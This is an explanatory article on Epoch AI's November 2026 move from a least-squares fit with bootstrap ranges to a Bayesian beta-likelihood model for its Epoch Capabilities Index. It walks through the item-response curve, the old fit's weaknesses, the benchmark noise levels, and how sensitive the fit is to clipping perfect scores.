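# Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian model for the Epoch Capabilities Index

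## What the index measures and what a Bayesian fit is

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of general AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI gives each AI model one score, estimated from results on many benchmarks at once. Each benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. On 4 November 2026, Epoch's Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced the frequentist procedure for estimating ECI scores with a Bayesian one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, say the change gives better-justified ranges around each score and a way to say how likely one AI model is to beat another. Barry (2026) makes the same claims in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

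In frequentist statistics, probability describes how often something happens over repeated trials. Bayesian statistics also uses it to describe how sure one should be of a fixed fact, such as how capable a particular AI model is.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark only works as a measure in the middle of its range. If two AI models both score 0%, or both score 100%, their results look identical even if one is far more capable. AI models improve quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top.

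Epoch's published scores on three mathematics benchmarks show the problem. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American high-school competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME at its medium thinking setting and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder still. The data don't include a GSM8K score for GPT-5, but one would add little because GPT-4 was already near the maximum.

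GPT-5, which scored 87% on Mock AIME, can be compared with Llama 2-70B, an older AI model whose only score in the data is 70% on GSM8K, through AI models that were tested on both benchmarks. Five models were, scoring between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on Mock AIME. Their results indicate how much harder the competition problems in Mock AIME are, and so how 70% on GSM8K compares with 87% on Mock AIME. This link is weak because all five models score near the floor on Mock AIME, where scores carry little information. With dozens of benchmarks, many of them of intermediate difficulty, there are far more links.

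Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call this "stitching" benchmarks together in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch and Google DeepMind collaborated on the paper, which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI (2026) said it launched the index as an independent product in October 2025 because saturation had made it harder to compare leading AI models on any single score. In its launch post, Epoch advertised the index of nearly 40 benchmarks as "saturation-proof". That holds only while people keep supplying harder benchmarks, because stitching could not separate the top AI models if they all scored 100% on every benchmark in the collection.

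### The curve

The statistical model comes from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together, even when students sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its central equation, which in words is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

and in symbols μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))). Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The other symbols are:

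- μ, the expected score of one AI model on one benchmark, between 0 and 1.
- C, the AI model's capability. This is the ECI.
- D, the benchmark's difficulty, which Epoch calls its EDI: the capability at which an AI model should score 50%.
- α, the benchmark's slope: how fast the expected score rises with capability near the difficulty.

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% when capability is far above difficulty and towards 0% when it is far below.

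Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
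| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The entries for an AI model at 150 can be checked by hand. The model is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On WeirdML, 4.6 × 0.08 = 0.368, exp(−0.368) is 0.692, and 1/1.692 is 59%. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 = 0.966, exp(−0.966) is 0.381, and 1/1.381 is 72%. (The same method gives 24% for ARC-AGI at ECI 140, which differs from the table, presumably because Epoch used an unrounded slope.) The last row is the capability gap between expected scores of 20% and 80%. A score of 80% requires slope × (capability − difficulty) to equal ln 4, or 1.386, and a score of 20% requires it to equal −1.386. The gap is therefore 2.77 divided by the slope, which is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

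A steep benchmark separates AI models more clearly, but over a narrower range of ECI scores. Around 145, one extra ECI point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. At higher scores, WeirdML separates AI models better. Bogaart and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. With the slopes above, the curve predicts scores of 99.3% and 99.8% for them on ARC-AGI, a gap that a few flawed questions could hide, and 87% and 91% on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues attribute the slope to the mix of tasks in a benchmark, because if the tasks are all about equally hard, an AI model goes from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a short range of ECI scores.

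Reading the curve backwards gives a capability from a score. An AI model that took only WeirdML and scored 59% has a capability near 150, and one that took only ARC-AGI and scored 25% has a capability near 140. The two models can be compared, at about ten points apart, even though they have no test in common.

That calculation took the difficulties and slopes as known, but Epoch doesn't set them by hand. The fit has to estimate them together with the capabilities, because an AI model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable AI models do badly on it. This is possible because there are many more scores than unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, or about five scores for each of the 255 capabilities, difficulties and slopes.

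The equation also assumes that one number can represent an AI model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The assumption is tolerable because benchmarks tend to rank AI models similarly. Epoch AI found a high degree of agreement between benchmarks and gives this as the motivation for the index. An AI model that excels at one narrow task can still have a low ECI.

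### The scores that go in

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models, none released before 2023. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. FrontierMath accounts for four of the 13 because Epoch lists two difficulty levels, each in an old and a new version. If a model has taken both versions, only the new score enters the fit. Outside leaderboards supply the results for another 32 benchmarks. The remaining 14 are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and for these Epoch relies on scores that AI developers report for their own models. Developers can publish only the flattering results. Epoch replies that its own runs and the independent leaderboards report scores whatever the outcome, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

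Before fitting, Epoch rescales some scores so that 0 means no skill and 1 means the best possible result. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives a score of 25%, so 25% becomes 0. Known errors in a benchmark lower the highest score a model can properly get, so Epoch rescales that score to 1. The old version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% on its easier level, so an AI model could properly score at most 57%. If Epoch simply divides by 0.57, GPT-5's score of 25% becomes about 44%.

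Many AI models also have settings, such as how long they think before answering, and these can matter more than the choice of AI model. In Epoch's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on Mock AIME at its ordinary setting and 78% with a large thinking budget. Epoch uses the highest score on each benchmark across settings, so the 78% would count. It pools settings only for AI models with the same name and release date, so two editions of GPT-4o from different months stay separate. The ECI therefore reflects an AI model's best score on each test, which may be noticeably higher than what a user gets by default.

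The figure of 264 counts AI models with at least four benchmark scores of any size. For the Bayesian fit, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling, so the number of AI models may differ. The stricter rule makes sense given the shape of the curve, because four scores of 1% would show that an AI model's capability is far below the difficulty of those benchmarks, but hardly anything about how far. An AI model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

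### What a difference in ECI means

An ECI of 174 means nothing on its own. Capability enters the equation only as capability minus difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. The scores therefore can't determine where zero lies or how big a point is, so Epoch sets both by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

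Differences between scores are meaningful relative to that 20-point gap. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. More precisely, a given ECI gain multiplies the odds on a benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, where the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100% (a score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1). Five extra ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and about 1.5 on WeirdML. This follows from the curve Epoch chose, and other measures of capability need not rise linearly with ECI. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. At that rate, ten points would correspond to a time horizon about four times as long.

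Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 represents about four months of progress.

A gap of that size may not reflect a real difference in capability, depending on how uncertain each score is. Under the previous fit, the published 90% ranges overlapped: 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Bayesian fit can give the probability that o3 is the more capable of the two.

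### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any scores are observed. It also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of an observed score for any values of those unknowns. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after taking the scores into account.

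Take an invented AI model whose capability must be 140, 145 or 150, with no reason beforehand to favour any of them. It tries ten ARC-AGI puzzles and solves seven. Suppose its chance on each puzzle is simply the expected score from the table above: 25%, 48% or 72%. (Epoch's actual likelihood deals with whole benchmark scores, but coin-tossing arithmetic is easier to follow.)

| Capability | Prior | Probability of 7 out of 10 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
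|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1/3 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 145 | 1/3 | 0.099 | 0.033 | 27% |
| 150 | 1/3 | 0.264 | 0.088 | 72% |

The result depends on the prior. Somebody who began with 60% on 145 and 20% on each of the others would end, after the same seven puzzles, with 53% on 145 and 47% on 150. This dependence is the standard complaint against Bayesian methods, and the standard reply is that more data reduces it. After 70 puzzles solved out of 100, both people would put more than 99.9% on 150. An AI model with only a handful of informative scores is closer to the seven-puzzle case, so its estimate depends more on the prior.

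Real capabilities can take more than three values. If the prior is instead spread evenly over a wide stretch of the scale, a score of seven out of ten gives a posterior with a mean of about 150. Its 5th percentile is about 144 and its 95th is about 156. The range between them is the 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the capability if one accepts the prior and the likelihood. The same posterior also gives other probabilities. For example, there is a 91% probability that this AI model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty of 145.4.

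A confidence interval, the frequentist counterpart, looks similar but means something different. Frequentists treat the capability as a fixed number, so they don't assign probabilities to where it lies. The 90% describes the procedure. If one collected fresh data many times and built an interval each time, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the true value. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a textbook procedure, gives a range of about 143 to 157 for the same seven out of ten. This is close to the Bayesian range, but it doesn't mean that this particular range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most readers interpret it that way anyway, which is partly why a guide for US defence testers from AFIT, the Air Force Institute of Technology, lists "more natural interpretability" among the advantages of Bayesian methods. However, a credible interval can be no better than the prior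 and likelihood used to compute it, so Epoch's claim to better-justified ranges depends on those two choices.

The invented example had one unknown, whereas the index has a capability for each of 264 AI models and a difficulty and a slope for each of 59 benchmarks. That makes 382 unknowns, not counting any that describe the noise in the scores. The posterior is a joint distribution over all of them, so uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty carries over into uncertainty about the capabilities of the AI models tested on it. For each AI model, Epoch publishes the posterior mean of its capability, which is the ECI, and the 90% credible interval around it.

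## How scores and ranges were computed before November 2026

Until November 2026, Epoch computed the ECI by least squares, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the expected scores as close as possible to the observed ones. The curve was the same as today's. Least squares gave only a single best value for each unknown, so Epoch needed a separate procedure to compute ranges.

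### The quantity it minimised

Least squares takes the gap between expected and observed score for every result in the data, squares it and adds up the squares. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents versions of the index limited to one field, such as mathematics. It gives the former fit in full because those versions still use it. The quantity to minimise is

sum of (expected score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes)

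where M is the number of AI models and B the number of benchmarks. The second term is a penalty on large values. M + 2B − 2 is the number of unknowns left after fixing two of them to set the scale. The domain versions take difficulties and slopes from the general index and search only for capabilities, whereas the former general fit searched for all three together.

Suppose an AI model scored 59% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone would put its capability near 150, and the ARC-AGI score alone would put it near 140. Ignoring the penalty, four candidate values for its capability compare as follows.

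| Capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% | 0.039 |
| 142 | 43% | 33% | 0.031 |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 0.062 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 0.225 |

The best value is about 142, much closer to the value implied by ARC-AGI, because the same error in capability produces a larger error in the predicted score on the steeper benchmark. The index therefore gives more weight to the benchmarks that, in Epoch AI's words, "carry the most signal".

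The real fit estimates the difficulties and slopes as well as the capabilities. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then ran a standard optimiser, which took a few seconds. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51, which converts to an ECI of 146.7, close to the 147.06 that Epoch published in September 2026.

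Epoch included the penalty to make the fitting more efficient. It also keeps the estimates finite, because without it the fit for an AI model with 100% on every benchmark would keep improving as its estimated capability rose towards infinity. In other cases the penalty has little effect. With the 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks in the paper, M + 2B − 2 is 253, so the penalty multiplies each squared unknown by about 0.0004. For GPT-5 that adds 0.0028 to the total, roughly as much as missing one benchmark score by five percentage points.

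The former fit is closer to a Bayesian one than its name suggests. Minimising squared misses plus this kind of penalty finds the peak of a posterior if scores scatter around the curve with the same bell-shaped spread everywhere and every unknown has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. In Ho and colleagues' cross-validation, the typical miss was about ten percentage points. With that much noise, the implied prior on capability has a standard deviation of about 5 units, or 120 ECI points, so it rules out almost nothing. Álvarez and Barry therefore replaced the implicit prior and likelihood with explicit ones, and used the whole posterior rather than its peak.

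The equal-spread assumption is the weaker of the two. On a benchmark of 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points when the expected score is 50%, but by about one when it is 99%. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight in both cases. On ARC-AGI, the step from 50% to 55% corresponds to about one ECI point and the step from 94% to 99% to about nine, so the old fit made poor use of scores near the ends of the range. When Ho and colleagues tested whether their misses followed a bell curve, one test did not reject it but three others did, and the researchers wrote that a more careful analysis would model the noise better. The Bayesian fit does this by letting the scatter shrink near 0% and 100%.

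### Where the ranges came from

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues set the length of each error bar by shifting one capability at a time until the fit's total loss rose by 5%. These bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but they have no known probability of containing the true value.

For the published 90% ranges Epoch used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting fresh data by drawing repeatedly from the data in hand. Epoch AI worked with 500 bootstrap samples of the index in its September 2026 analysis of the frontier. The domain-specific documentation describes how the drawing works there, and the general index probably did it the same way:

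1. For each AI model, draw at random from its own benchmark results, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as before. Some scores now appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Run the fit again on the new data.
3. Rescale the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
4. After many repetitions, sort each AI model's estimates and report the 5th and 95th percentiles.

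The domain-specific indices now combine bootstrapping with the Bayesian fit. Epoch takes about 1,000 posterior draws from the general index and bootstraps ten times within each, which makes 10,000 refits. The cybersecurity index instead starts from a separate frequentist fit with 34 extra benchmarks and 200 bootstrap samples, which makes 2,000 refits.

A bootstrap range shows how far an estimate would move if the AI model had taken a different selection of similar tests. The bootstrap treats the selection as random, although evaluators choose which benchmarks to run and developers choose which results to report. As with any confidence interval, the 90% is how often the procedure should produce a range that contains the true value. For the bootstrap, that figure becomes accurate only as the number of scores grows.

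The invented AI model shows how the ranges become lopsided. Two draws from its two scores give WeirdML twice a quarter of the time, and the refit then lands near 150. They give ARC-AGI twice another quarter of the time, with a refit near 140, and one of each the remaining half, with a refit near 142. The 90% range is therefore 140 to 150, which extends two points below the estimate of 142 and eight points above it.

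Epoch's September 2026 data contain ranges of this kind.

| AI model | ECI | 90% range | Points below | Points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 143.82 | 140.52 to 157.77 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 135.16 | 124.33 to 136.92 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 151.28 to 155.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

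The range for Qwen3-Max, an AI model from Alibaba, runs from below Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.80) to above GPT-5.4 (156.49), which came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The range is probably this wide because one or two of Qwen3-Max's benchmark scores were well above what the rest implied. Refits that happened to draw those scores repeatedly would have placed Qwen3-Max far higher.

o1-mini's range probably has a different cause. Four AI models with scores close to 130 (Llama 3.1-405B, the August 2024 GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Phi-4) all have ranges that extend 4.3 to 5.8 points down and less than 2 points up. It would be odd for their individual scores to produce the same pattern. But they share an anchor. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out higher in many refits than in the original fit, fixing it at 130 again would push its neighbours down. The effect should fade towards the other anchor at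 150, and it does: the lower part of the range is 3.7 points for o1-mini at 137, 2.4 for DeepSeek-R1 at 140 and 1.8 for o1 at 143. Above 150 it should reverse, and the range for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161, does extend further up (3.4 points) than down (2.3).

If this explanation is right, the ranges overstate the uncertainty about which of two AI models with similar scores is better. Models scoring near 130 move down together in the same refits, so their ranges can overlap heavily even though their order hardly changes.

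### With only a handful of scores

Ho and colleagues' data averaged about seven scores per AI model, and only a fifth of the possible pairs of AI model and benchmark had a score. They dropped any AI model with fewer than four scores. When they loosened that rule, the overall results stayed similar, but more AI models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

Four scores are very few for a bootstrap. Only 9% of resamples contain all four, and each score is missing from 32% of resamples. More than a third of the refits place the AI model using only one or two distinct scores, fewer than the rule was meant to allow.

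This usually makes the ranges too narrow. For example, when an average is estimated from four measurements drawn from a bell curve, the bootstrapped 90% range is only about 60% as wide as the textbook range for small samples, and it contains the true average only about 75% of the time. This happens because resampling can't produce values more extreme than those already observed, and four observations seldom include the extremes. The ECI fit is more complicated, so its ranges could be too narrow by a larger or smaller amount.

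The bootstrap works worst when an AI model's scores agree by chance. Suppose four scores all imply a capability of 150. Every resample also implies 150, so if the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the range has zero width. The AI model would look better measured than one with twenty scores that disagree slightly. The problem is worse in the domain-specific indices, where two benchmarks are enough and the bootstrap can produce only three different sets of scores. The 1,000 posterior draws help there because they add uncertainty about the benchmarks even when resampling adds none.

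### Were frequentist methods at fault?

Epoch AI switched mainly to get better-justified ranges and to compare AI models directly. It also notes that Bayesian modelling "naturally incorporates uncertainty in its outputs".

Most of the old fit's weaknesses come from least squares and from this form of the bootstrap, and frequentist methods could have fixed them. Maximum likelihood, the standard frequentist method, finds the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. It works with any likelihood, including one in which the scatter shrinks near 0 and 1 and differs between benchmarks. The parametric bootstrap is a known remedy for the collapse to zero width. It generates new scores by adding random noise of the estimated size to each expected score, instead of redrawing old scores. Four scores that agree by luck would then get a range that reflects how noisy benchmarks generally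 are.

Small samples are a harder problem for frequentists, because many of their standard ranges rely on approximations that need plenty of data, and four scores for an AI model are too few. A Bayesian posterior doesn't rely on these approximations, though with so few scores it depends more on the prior. On this point, Epoch's first reason does favour Bayesian methods themselves, although a better noise assumption alone would have produced much of the improvement.

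The old method also allowed direct comparisons between two AI models. Every refit included a capability for every AI model, so Epoch could have counted how many of its 500 refits put o3 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. It already fitted the frontier trend separately in each refit to get a range for the annual rate of progress. Counting within refits would also have correctly accounted for the shared movement around an anchor. With 500 refits, a share near 70% would have a simulation error of about two percentage points, which is accurate enough for most uses.

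The share of refits in which o3 scores higher isn't quite the probability that o3 is more capable. Suppose that four scores for one AI model all imply 150 and four for another all imply 149, with the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. The first model would score higher in every refit, but eight noisy scores can't justify certainty about a one-point gap. A parametric bootstrap would give a more sensible share, usually close to the probability from a Bayesian method with a vague prior if there were plenty of data. But that share would still be how often repeated experiments favour one AI model, and a probability that o3 is more capable requires a Bayesian method.

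### How the Bayesian version came about

In 2025, before Epoch's switch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released HiBayES, a framework and software package for analysing AI evaluation results with Bayesian statistics. It covers question-and-answer benchmarks and tests in which an AI model carries out a multi-step task, and it is meant especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

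The "Hi" in HiBayES stands for hierarchical. A hierarchical statistical model assumes that related quantities, such as an AI model's success rates on several similar tasks, come from a common distribution, and it estimates both the quantities and the distribution. The estimate for a task with little data therefore also uses data from the other tasks. The Bayesian ECI treats the slopes and noise levels of benchmarks the same way. HiBayES builds on generalised linear models, in which the unknowns are added together before a curve turns the sum into a probability. The ECI's curve doesn't fit that form because it multiplies one unknown, the slope, by the difference between two others.

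Barry, an independent statistical consultant who wrote about the ECI on Substack, developed the Bayesian version of the index. He had already given feedback on Ho and colleagues' paper and worked with Epoch on the domain-specific indices and on an April 2026 report about whether AI progress had accelerated. He had also spent months studying how modelling assumptions affect the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

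In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Barry announced that he would start at Epoch on 25 May 2026 as a senior researcher in charge of the ECI. He had nearly finished the last of his three posts on the index. He noted that he had done the analysis for that post before he began working with Epoch, and hoped it would not seem too biased. By the end of August, other researchers had rebuilt his Bayesian version of the index and extended it from one capability to four separate skills. Epoch adopted its own Bayesian version in November, in the report Barry wrote with Álvarez. The main published case for the new method therefore comes from the person who devised it and now runs the index.

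## How the new model expects scores to scatter

Real scores land above or below the curve. The earlier least-squares fit weighted misses of the same size equally. Álvarez and Barry instead chose a likelihood in which scores scatter less near 0% and 100% and some benchmarks are noisier than others.

### The beta distribution

The likelihood uses the beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set the shape. The density at a score y, which measures how probable scores close to y are, is proportional to

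y^(a − 1) × (1 − y)^(b − 1)

If a and b are equal and well above 1, the curve is a symmetrical hump centred on 50%. Raising a and lowering b moves the hump towards 100% and gives it a longer tail on the left. Once b drops below 1, the hump disappears and the density rises without limit as the score approaches 100%.

A bell curve suits benchmark scores badly because it extends below 0% and above 100%. With a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of ten points, it puts 31% of its probability above 100%. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses*, call the beta distribution the dominant choice among likelihood-based methods for data with a lower and an upper limit. The beta distribution stays within those limits, and its spread and lopsidedness can change with the mean. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, had already extended item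 response theory, which usually deals with right and wrong answers, to continuous scores. Their version beat a more standard one on every dataset from an online exam platform.

Epoch AI gives the likelihood as

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution", μ is the expected score from the curve, and σ is the benchmark's noise level. The formula for k looks arbitrary, but Epoch chose it to make σ easy to interpret. The derivation takes three steps:

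1. The mean of a beta distribution is a/(a + b). Here a + b = k, so the mean is μk/k = μ. Scores scatter around the curve, as they should.
2. The variance is mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1), which here is μ(1 − μ)/(k + 1).
3. Since k = 1/(4σ²) − 1, k + 1 is 1/(4σ²). The variance is therefore 4σ²μ(1 − μ), and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)).

When the expected score is 50%, the square root is one half and the standard deviation equals σ. The standard deviation shrinks to zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The noise level σ must be below 0.5, because k would otherwise be zero or negative.

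The typical miss in Ho and colleagues' data was about ten percentage points, so σ = 0.1 is a realistic value. With that value, 4σ² is 0.04 and k is 0.96/0.04 = 24.

| Expected score | a | b | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 10 points |
| 90% | 21.6 | 2.4 | 6 points |
| 99% | 23.76 | 0.24 | 2 points |

The distribution's shape changes along with its spread. At an expected score of 90%, the most probable score is about 94%, and the long left tail brings the mean down to 90%. At an expected score of 99%, b is below 1, so the density is highest at 100%. An AI model with that expected score has a 45% chance of scoring above 99.9%, and occasional much lower scores keep the mean at 99%.

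### Where the scatter comes from

Some of the scatter comes from luck with questions. If an AI model answers n questions independently and has a chance μ of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its score is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Epoch's formula gives the same value when σ = 1/(2√n), so scores on a benchmark with σ = 0.1 scatter as much as scores on a 25-question test. If luck were the only source of scatter, a benchmark with 400 questions would have a σ of 0.025.

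Much of the remaining scatter probably comes from AI models that are better at some kinds of task than at others. Before the switch, a September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's author page *Alexander Barry* gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.1, the four extra points in mathematics would raise its expected score from 50% to 60%.

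Scatter of this kind shrinks faster near the ends of the score range than Epoch's formula allows. Four ECI points change the expected score by about ten percentage points in the middle of that curve, but by only about 0.4 percentage points where the expected score is 99%. A formula with σ = 0.1 gives two percentage points there. The likelihood may therefore allow too much scatter near the ends on benchmarks where specialised skills cause most of the noise. The researchers who extended Barry's version to four skills found that observed scores fell near the middle of the predicted ranges more often than they should have, so their statistical model predicted too much scatter overall. This is only weak evidence about Epoch's fit, which has one capability per AI model and uses different data.

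### Why each benchmark has its own noise level

Some benchmarks give more erratic results than others, so the fit estimates a separate σ for each one from how far its scores fall from the curve. If AI models of similar capability get very different scores on a benchmark, a small σ would make those scores nearly impossible, so the posterior moves towards larger values. It moves towards smaller values when every score lies close to the curve, because a large σ would assign too much probability to scores far from it. The prior on σ matters more when a benchmark has few scores.

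A score on a noisy benchmark counts for less because a wider range of capabilities could have produced it. The AI model in the earlier example scored 59% on WeirdML, implying a capability near 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI, implying one near 140. If both benchmarks have a σ of 0.1, the beta likelihood peaks at 141.7, close to the 142 from least squares. If ARC-AGI's σ were 0.2 instead, its score would count for less and the peak would move to about 144.

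This weighting can penalise a good benchmark. The fit measures only how far scores fall from the curve, so it gives a large σ and little influence both to badly made benchmarks and to well-made ones that test an unusual skill. That is reasonable for an index of general capability, since the weighting favours what the benchmarks have in common. But a new benchmark of an important skill that the others miss would also have little effect on the index.

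Epoch AI does not make this adjustment in its domain-specific indices, so a noisy mathematics benchmark counts as much as a less noisy one with the same slope and difficulty.

### How much one score reveals

To turn the scatter in scores into uncertainty about capability, divide it by the steepness of the curve. If scores typically miss by five points and the curve rises by five points per ECI point, one score locates capability to within about one ECI point. The steepness at an expected score μ is αμ(1 − μ), where α is the slope, so

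uncertainty in ECI points ≈ 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)) / (αμ(1 − μ)) = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

Doubling the noise doubles the uncertainty, and so does halving the slope. Each score's weight in a combined estimate is proportional to one over its uncertainty squared, so four scores on a benchmark with σ = 0.2 count as much as one on a benchmark with σ = 0.1, other things being equal. The last factor, √(μ(1 − μ)), is largest when the expected score is 50%, which happens when capability equals difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes the same pattern for single test questions, where a steep curve makes a question more informative, especially when its difficulty is close to the AI model's ability.

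Epoch AI has said that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for the best AI models, which score near 100% on easy benchmarks, but easy benchmarks are more informative for weak models because they score near zero on the hard ones.

In a toy calculation with Epoch's public code, a high score measures capability much less precisely than a middling one. On the harder level of FrontierMath, a score of 50% puts an AI model's capability at about 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. These figures imply a slope of about 0.20 and a noise level of about 0.038, and they assume the same noise everywhere on the curve, as the former fit did. Epoch's new formula would reduce the noise at 95% from 3.8 percentage points to 1.7, and the uncertainty from 4 ECI points to about 1.7. The new likelihood therefore gives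 high scores considerably more weight than a constant-noise fit would.

The formula above is an approximation that works well when the scatter is roughly bell-shaped. Near the limits, the beta distribution is far from bell-shaped, and a full calculation gives different results. That calculation uses the Fisher information, a standard measure of how well data can distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity. The table shows the approximate and full results for σ = 0.1, an assumed value for these two benchmarks.

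| Expected score | ARC-AGI, approximate | ARC-AGI, full | WeirdML, approximate | WeirdML, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 4.6 | 25 | 12.2 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 4.8 | 79 | 12.5 |

In the approximate columns, a nearly saturated benchmark provides almost no information about capability, as Epoch AI warns. In the full columns, the uncertainty levels off at one over the slope. Under a beta distribution, scores of 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999% are clearly different and indicate different capabilities.

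No real benchmark can record such differences. On a 100-question test, the next score above 99% is 100%. The beta likelihood treats scores near the limit as more precise than they are, so the number used for a perfect score strongly affects the fit.

### Clipping

The fit can't use a perfect score, because at y = 1 the factor (1 − y)^(b − 1) is zero if b is above 1 and infinite if b is below 1. Kosmidis and Zeileis explain that a single score of exactly 0 or 1 makes the likelihood unusable, however large the dataset. Until version 3.2, a widely used software package for beta regression returned an error for such data.

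Epoch's solution is to clip the scores before fitting, raising any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering any score above 0.999 to 0.999. This changes a score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

On 17 November 2026, thirteen days after Epoch's report, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to this step. The beta formula shows where such sensitivity comes from. Suppose an AI model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with k = 24, and compare two possibilities: that its expected score is 99%, and that it is 90%. The density under the first divided by the density under the second measures how strongly the result supports 99% over 90%. Most of the formula cancels, leaving

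support ratio = constant × (y / (1 − y))^(k × (0.99 − 0.90))

The exponent is 24 × 0.09 = 2.16. If Epoch clipped scores at 0.99, the odds y/(1 − y) would be 99 and the ratio about 8. Clipping at 0.999 would raise the odds to 999 and the ratio to about 1,225. That change of less than one percentage point would make the same perfect score 147 times as strong as evidence. A cut-off of 0.9999 would raise the ratio to about 177,000. On ARC-AGI, expected scores of 90% and 99% correspond to capabilities of about 156 and 167, so the cut-off can affect the ECI itself.

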